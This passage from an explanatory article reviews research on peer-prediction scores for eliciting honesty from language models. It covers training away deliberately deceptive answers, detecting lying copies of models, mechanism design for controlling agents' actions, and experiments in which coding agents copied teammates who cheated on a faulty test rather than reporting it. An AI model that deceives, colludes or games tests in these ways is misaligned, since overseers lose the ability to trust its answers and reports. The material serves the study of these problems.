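The second theorem does not require the agents to share a prior. It assumes instead that their priors come from the same distribution, and that there are upper limits on how strongly one agent's answer can bear on another's and on how far two agents' probabilities for the same answer can differ. If there are enough participants and experts, honesty is then approximately an equilibrium, meaning that an agent who lies while the others are honest gains at most a small amount.

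The theorem's formula requires many agents. If the designer tolerates a gain from lying as large as the sum of the two limits, and accepts a 5% chance that the guarantee fails, a question with four possible answers needs 71 participants and 71 experts. If an answer can be any text of up to about a thousand characters, it needs about 79,000 of each. The main training experiment used four participants and one expert, so the theorem doesn't guarantee its results. Both theorems also cover only one liar at a time, and Qiu and colleagues leave collusion to later work.

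### Undoing deceptive training

For that experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then collected answers from four copies of the original model, one of them instructed to deceive, and scored the answers with an expert model of only 135 million parameters. The questions came from a set of 37,079 covering 85 subjects. They used the scores to build 120,000 pairs, each with a high-scoring and a low-scoring answer to the same question, and trained the deceptive model to prefer the high-scoring ones.

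This recovered most of the accuracy lost in the deceptive training. Pairs ranked by a judge, a model that grades each answer, recovered less, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

Three of the four copies were honest, so most answers were truthful from the start. The researchers also computed all the scores before training, so the model being trained could not influence its peers' answers or converge with them on a shared lie. The experiment therefore does not show which equilibrium models would reach if they trained against one another.

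### A small expert against a large judge

Qiu and colleagues also compared judges' scores and peer scores as ways to detect lies. They instructed some copies of a model to answer honestly and others to answer falsely but convincingly, then measured how well each kind of score told them apart. The judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size. Peer scores detected deception better as the size gap widened, and worked well when participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert.

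They argue that an expert that can solve a problem alone hardly needs the source's answer. A weak expert depends on that answer, so an honest one helps it more and a false one misleads it more. They found the same trend with MisleadLM, a model that had come to give deceptive answers through ordinary training on human ratings.

A small expert is not always better, however. Qiu and colleagues counted how often the honest copy of a model outscored its deceptive copy. With SmolLM-360M as the expert, the honest copy of a 3-billion-parameter model scored higher 80% of the time, but the rate was the same for a 7-billion-parameter expert and a model about a fifth of its size. With another 7-billion-parameter expert and copies of that same model, the rate was only 53%.

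Telling right answers from wrong ones is a different task, and there the expert's size mattered a great deal. The next table gives the correlation between each score and whether the answer was correct, for participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters:

| Parameters of the expert or judge | Peer score | Judge's grade |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
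| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Even good scores correlate weakly with a yes-or-no outcome, but the change of sign is a problem. With the largest expert, wrong answers scored higher on average than right ones. The correlation between average peer score and accuracy also varied by subject, at 0.80 in mathematics and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues advise designers to choose an expert by testing candidates on some questions with known answers. The method then needs some trusted reports, though a small number may be enough.

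### When most participants lie

One test by Qiu and colleagues comes close to varying the share of truthful agents. They made one, two or three of four copies of Llama-3.1-8B deceptive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, the deceptive copies scored lower than the honest ones when only one copy was deceptive, and higher when two or three were. Honest copies therefore scored higher only when they were the majority, which fits the threshold of one half for swapped labels in the restaurant example.

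Honesty did better with SmolLM-360M as the expert. The researchers tested whether each copy would have scored more by answering honestly while the others' answers stayed the same, which is the comparison that matters for an equilibrium. On the whole it would have, even when three of the four copies were deceptive. When they compared the copies' actual scores, the results with three deceptive copies were mixed. So a minority of honest models can be enough, but that depends on the expert, and no theorem establishes which experts are suitable. Because the copies followed fixed instructions, the test shows which answers score well, not what models would choose.

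In *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*, Jiang, Feng and Mehta (2025) tested a different score, the difference payment, against a coordinated group. They use it to choose which web pages a language model should summarize. To score a page, another model breaks the other pages into single claims and records whether each page supports or contradicts them. These positions are the pages' reports. On questions from the ClashEval set, with four reliable pages and two misleading ones, a plain summary gave the right answer 3.3% of the time. Dropping the low-scoring pages raised this to 74.3%.

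The researchers then added four pages that contradicted every claim. Scoring by majority rewarded these pages and lifted a misleading page above the truthful ones. The difference payment gave the four added pages scores near zero, as it does to diners who always say "good". However, the four reliable pages had an advantage because they were all paraphrases or summaries of the same correct answer. Independent honest pages would agree less often.

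### Judges that earn a determinant

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, pay several models for judging another model's answers. One model, the generator, answers questions. Three others, the discriminators, each report whether an answer is correct, and their majority vote serves as feedback to the generator. The judges' reward is Kong's determinant score, which they compute from counts. Suppose two judges, A and B, report on four answers:

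| | B says "correct" | B says "wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| **A says "correct"** | 2 | 1 |
| **A says "wrong"** | 0 | 1 |

The determinant is 2 × 1 − 1 × 0 = 2. As in the restaurant example, it would be 0 if B always said "correct", and if B swapped the labels, only its sign would change. The scheme computes a second determinant from another group of answers and pays the product of the two. For two judges whose reports match like those of truthful diners, the determinant averages 1.08 per group of four answers, which makes the average payment 1.17.

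Swapping reverses both signs, so a judge that swaps earns as much as a truthful one whatever its peers do. A truthful judge can therefore rule out fewer equilibria here than under the difference payment. It still breaks the equilibrium in which everyone always says "correct", because only an informative report earns anything when scored against a truthful one.

Chen and colleagues prove that the judges' strategies converge to a truthful equilibrium, which they call unique. The proof assumes that the judges start near truthful reporting and that the designer keeps them there, so swapped labels never come up. The result gives no reason to expect that judges who begin elsewhere would become honest.

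In the experiments, three models with about 7 billion parameters each played ten rounds on groups of eight questions. The game adjusted the probabilities they gave to each report but not their parameters. The table compares the majority vote afterwards with the best of four other ways of choosing answers, and with the most accurate single judge before the game, on four multiple-choice tests:

| Test | Best other method | Best single judge | After the game |
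|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 88.6% | 90.4% | 91.8% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 78.0% | 82.9% | 87.0% |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 60.0% | 62.7% | 70.7% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 18.1% | 17.4% | 22.5% |

The gains over the other methods are about 10 points on two of the tests. They are smaller when compared with the best judge, because the other methods also took a majority vote and two of the judges were weak. One judge rose from 57% to 86% on ARC-Challenge, mostly by catching up with the strongest judge. On GPQA, all the figures are below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options.

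### Incentives that training does not follow

An equilibrium helps only if training reaches it. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tested this on prover–estimator debate, a game that researchers designed so that honest argument would win. The prover splits a claim about a long text into smaller claims. The estimator gives a probability that each is true, and the prover picks the one that it expects the estimator to have misjudged most. They repeat this until the claim is simple enough for a stronger model to check. (In debate research, "cross-examination" means questioning a copy of the opponent, not scoring reports against a possibly truthful peer.)

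Guan and Hou trained models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to play both roles, rewarding the estimator for accurate probabilities and the prover for exposing inaccurate ones. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. In a sample debate its probabilities were all close to 0.5, equivalent to a coin toss. The prover's average reward stayed negative or near zero.

Guan and Hou describe this as a collapse into uninformative play and conclude that incentives that are good in theory need not produce good behavior through training. Their data support a narrower conclusion. A standard measure of how far the prover had moved from its starting point stayed almost flat, so the prover had barely learned anything, let alone a bad equilibrium. They list small models, short debates and a noisy checker among the likely causes. The result is still a warning for peer scoring, because every debate ended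 with a trusted checker and the models failed to learn from it.

Training with a peer score as the live reward can work, however. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) used one to reduce sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they seem to want to hear. The score was Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that are more common than predicted. The researchers sampled a group of responses from one model to a true-or-false question, with a user pressing for one answer, and scored the responses against one another. After training, the model changed its answer under pressure 4% of the time, down from 23%, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%.

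One paper proves that in a very large group a sycophantic response scores lower than an honest one, whatever share of the group is sycophantic, so no minimum share of truthful responses would be needed. But the proof treats each response as an independent draw from the model's belief, so "honest" means faithful to that belief, which may be false. In the experiments, the robust version of the scheme, which rewards agreement, did not reduce sycophancy, while Peer Truth Serum, which gives a higher score for agreeing on a rarer answer, did.

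### Controlling what agents do as well as what they say

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) applies peer scores to AI agents that take actions as well as make reports. In its example, a state is 1 or 0 with equal probability. If the state is 1, both agents are of type H. If it is 0, one is H and the other is L. Each agent prefers action 1 in either state, but the human wants both to take the action that matches the state. Only the agents know their types, and two truthful reports of H reveal that the state is 1.

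An agent of type H believes that the other is H with probability 2/3. An agent of type L is certain of it. The designer scores their reports by the method of Miller and colleagues, with the quadratic score:

| Agent's type | Average score for reporting H | Average score for reporting L |
|---|---|---|
| H | 5/9 | 1/3 |
| L | 7/9 | 1 |

Each type gains 2/9 by telling the truth. The designer multiplies the score by any positive number, subtracts whatever the agent gains from its preferred action, and sets an infinite penalty for any action other than the right one. Telling the truth and obeying is then an equilibrium, and the human always gets the right action.

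The example assumes that the designer knows what each type believes about the other agent. Qiu and colleagues avoid this assumption by having an expert model supply the probabilities. The example also assumes unlimited rewards, and Bergemann and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that a reward in training need not cost money.

Truthful reporting is still not the only equilibrium. Suppose the first agent always reports L and the second always reports H. The first earns 1 and would earn 7/9 by switching, while the second earns 1/9 and would lose 1 by switching. Neither has a reason to change, and the human gets action 0 every time, which is wrong half the time. If each agent thinks the other may be truthful, this remains an equilibrium until that probability reaches one half. As with the agreement payment, larger rewards don't lower the threshold.

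### Honest models with the same wrong beliefs

A truthful agent reports its signal, which for a language model is whatever its training has led it to treat as true. If several models learned the same mistake, they can all be wrong while reporting honestly.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that when two models both get a question wrong, they often give the same wrong answer, and that this happens more often with more accurate models. On one set of questions, a model from Google and one from Writer, a company with no publicly stated connection to Google, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that models from different providers share some of the errors they make with high confidence.

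Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measure how often two models both accept a false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Two models that each accept 20% of false claims would both accept 4% of them if their errors were independent. With a correlation of 0.36, the average Gorbett and colleagues found for one way of reading models from the same family, they would both accept 9.8%. With 0.26, the average across families, they would both accept 8.2%. Mixing families therefore helps only a little, and in one of the comparisons by Gorbett and colleagues it did not help at all. Up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. Gorbett and colleagues also cite a finding that nine leading models acting as judges provide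 about as much information as two independent ones.

Suppose two models share false beliefs about one claim in ten, a third model is right about everything, and all three report honestly. Suppose also that half of all reports are "true", so any two models match on unrelated claims half the time. Under the difference payment, each misled model earns an average of 0.45 and the third earns 0.40. If the third model can tell which claims the others get wrong, it can raise its payment to 0.50 by repeating their mistakes.

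A truthful model in the pool can therefore stop the others from ignoring their signals, but it can't correct an error that they share, and the payments penalize it for not sharing that error. The shared error works like the tablecloths that all diners can see, except that reporting it is honest. In the experiments of Chen and colleagues, two of the three judges were Qwen models or derived from one, and one of these was the same model as the generator. Chen and colleagues assume that the judges' errors are independent because the judges work separately, but the errors are not independent if the judges learned them from the same source.

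Qiu and colleagues have a partial answer. Their score rewards an answer for helping to predict another, even if the two don't match. A correct solution to a tricky problem may help to predict where a weaker model will go wrong, so an expert familiar with common mistakes could reward the better answer. The negative correlations between score and correctness for larger experts suggest that this is unreliable. An outside check on the claims that all models accept would address the problem more directly, since no disagreement would flag an error in them.

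### Cheating that spreads by example

Models that can see one another's work may also copy it even when they are not rewarded for agreeing. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents on programming problems. Each problem had one faulty test that correct code failed. Agents were instructed not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to report any problem they could not solve as stated. In one experiment, 4% of agents cheated after seeing only honest work by teammates, while 94% cheated after seeing a cheat labeled as accepted.

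Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which one always cheated and 64 were always honest. The rest saw the latest code of six neighbors. When the honest agents said nothing, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% within three rounds. Posting warnings that the test was faulty largely kept the cheating from spreading, and the share was 12% after three rounds. Seeing honest work fail could even encourage cheating. In another experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test, and none did when they saw no earlier work.

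The models behaved very differently. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

No agent in these experiments earned anything by matching another, so they do not test a peer-prediction scheme, but they are evidence about how a population of models would behave at the start of one. In such a scheme, a truthful agent influences others by making lies less profitable, whereas Vaid's silent honest agents did not affect anyone's rewards. A scheme that shows agents earlier reports, or which reports earned the most, would give them the same opportunity to copy. Miller and colleagues keep each report hidden until the next rater has given hers, and a designer who scores language models has the same reason to do so.
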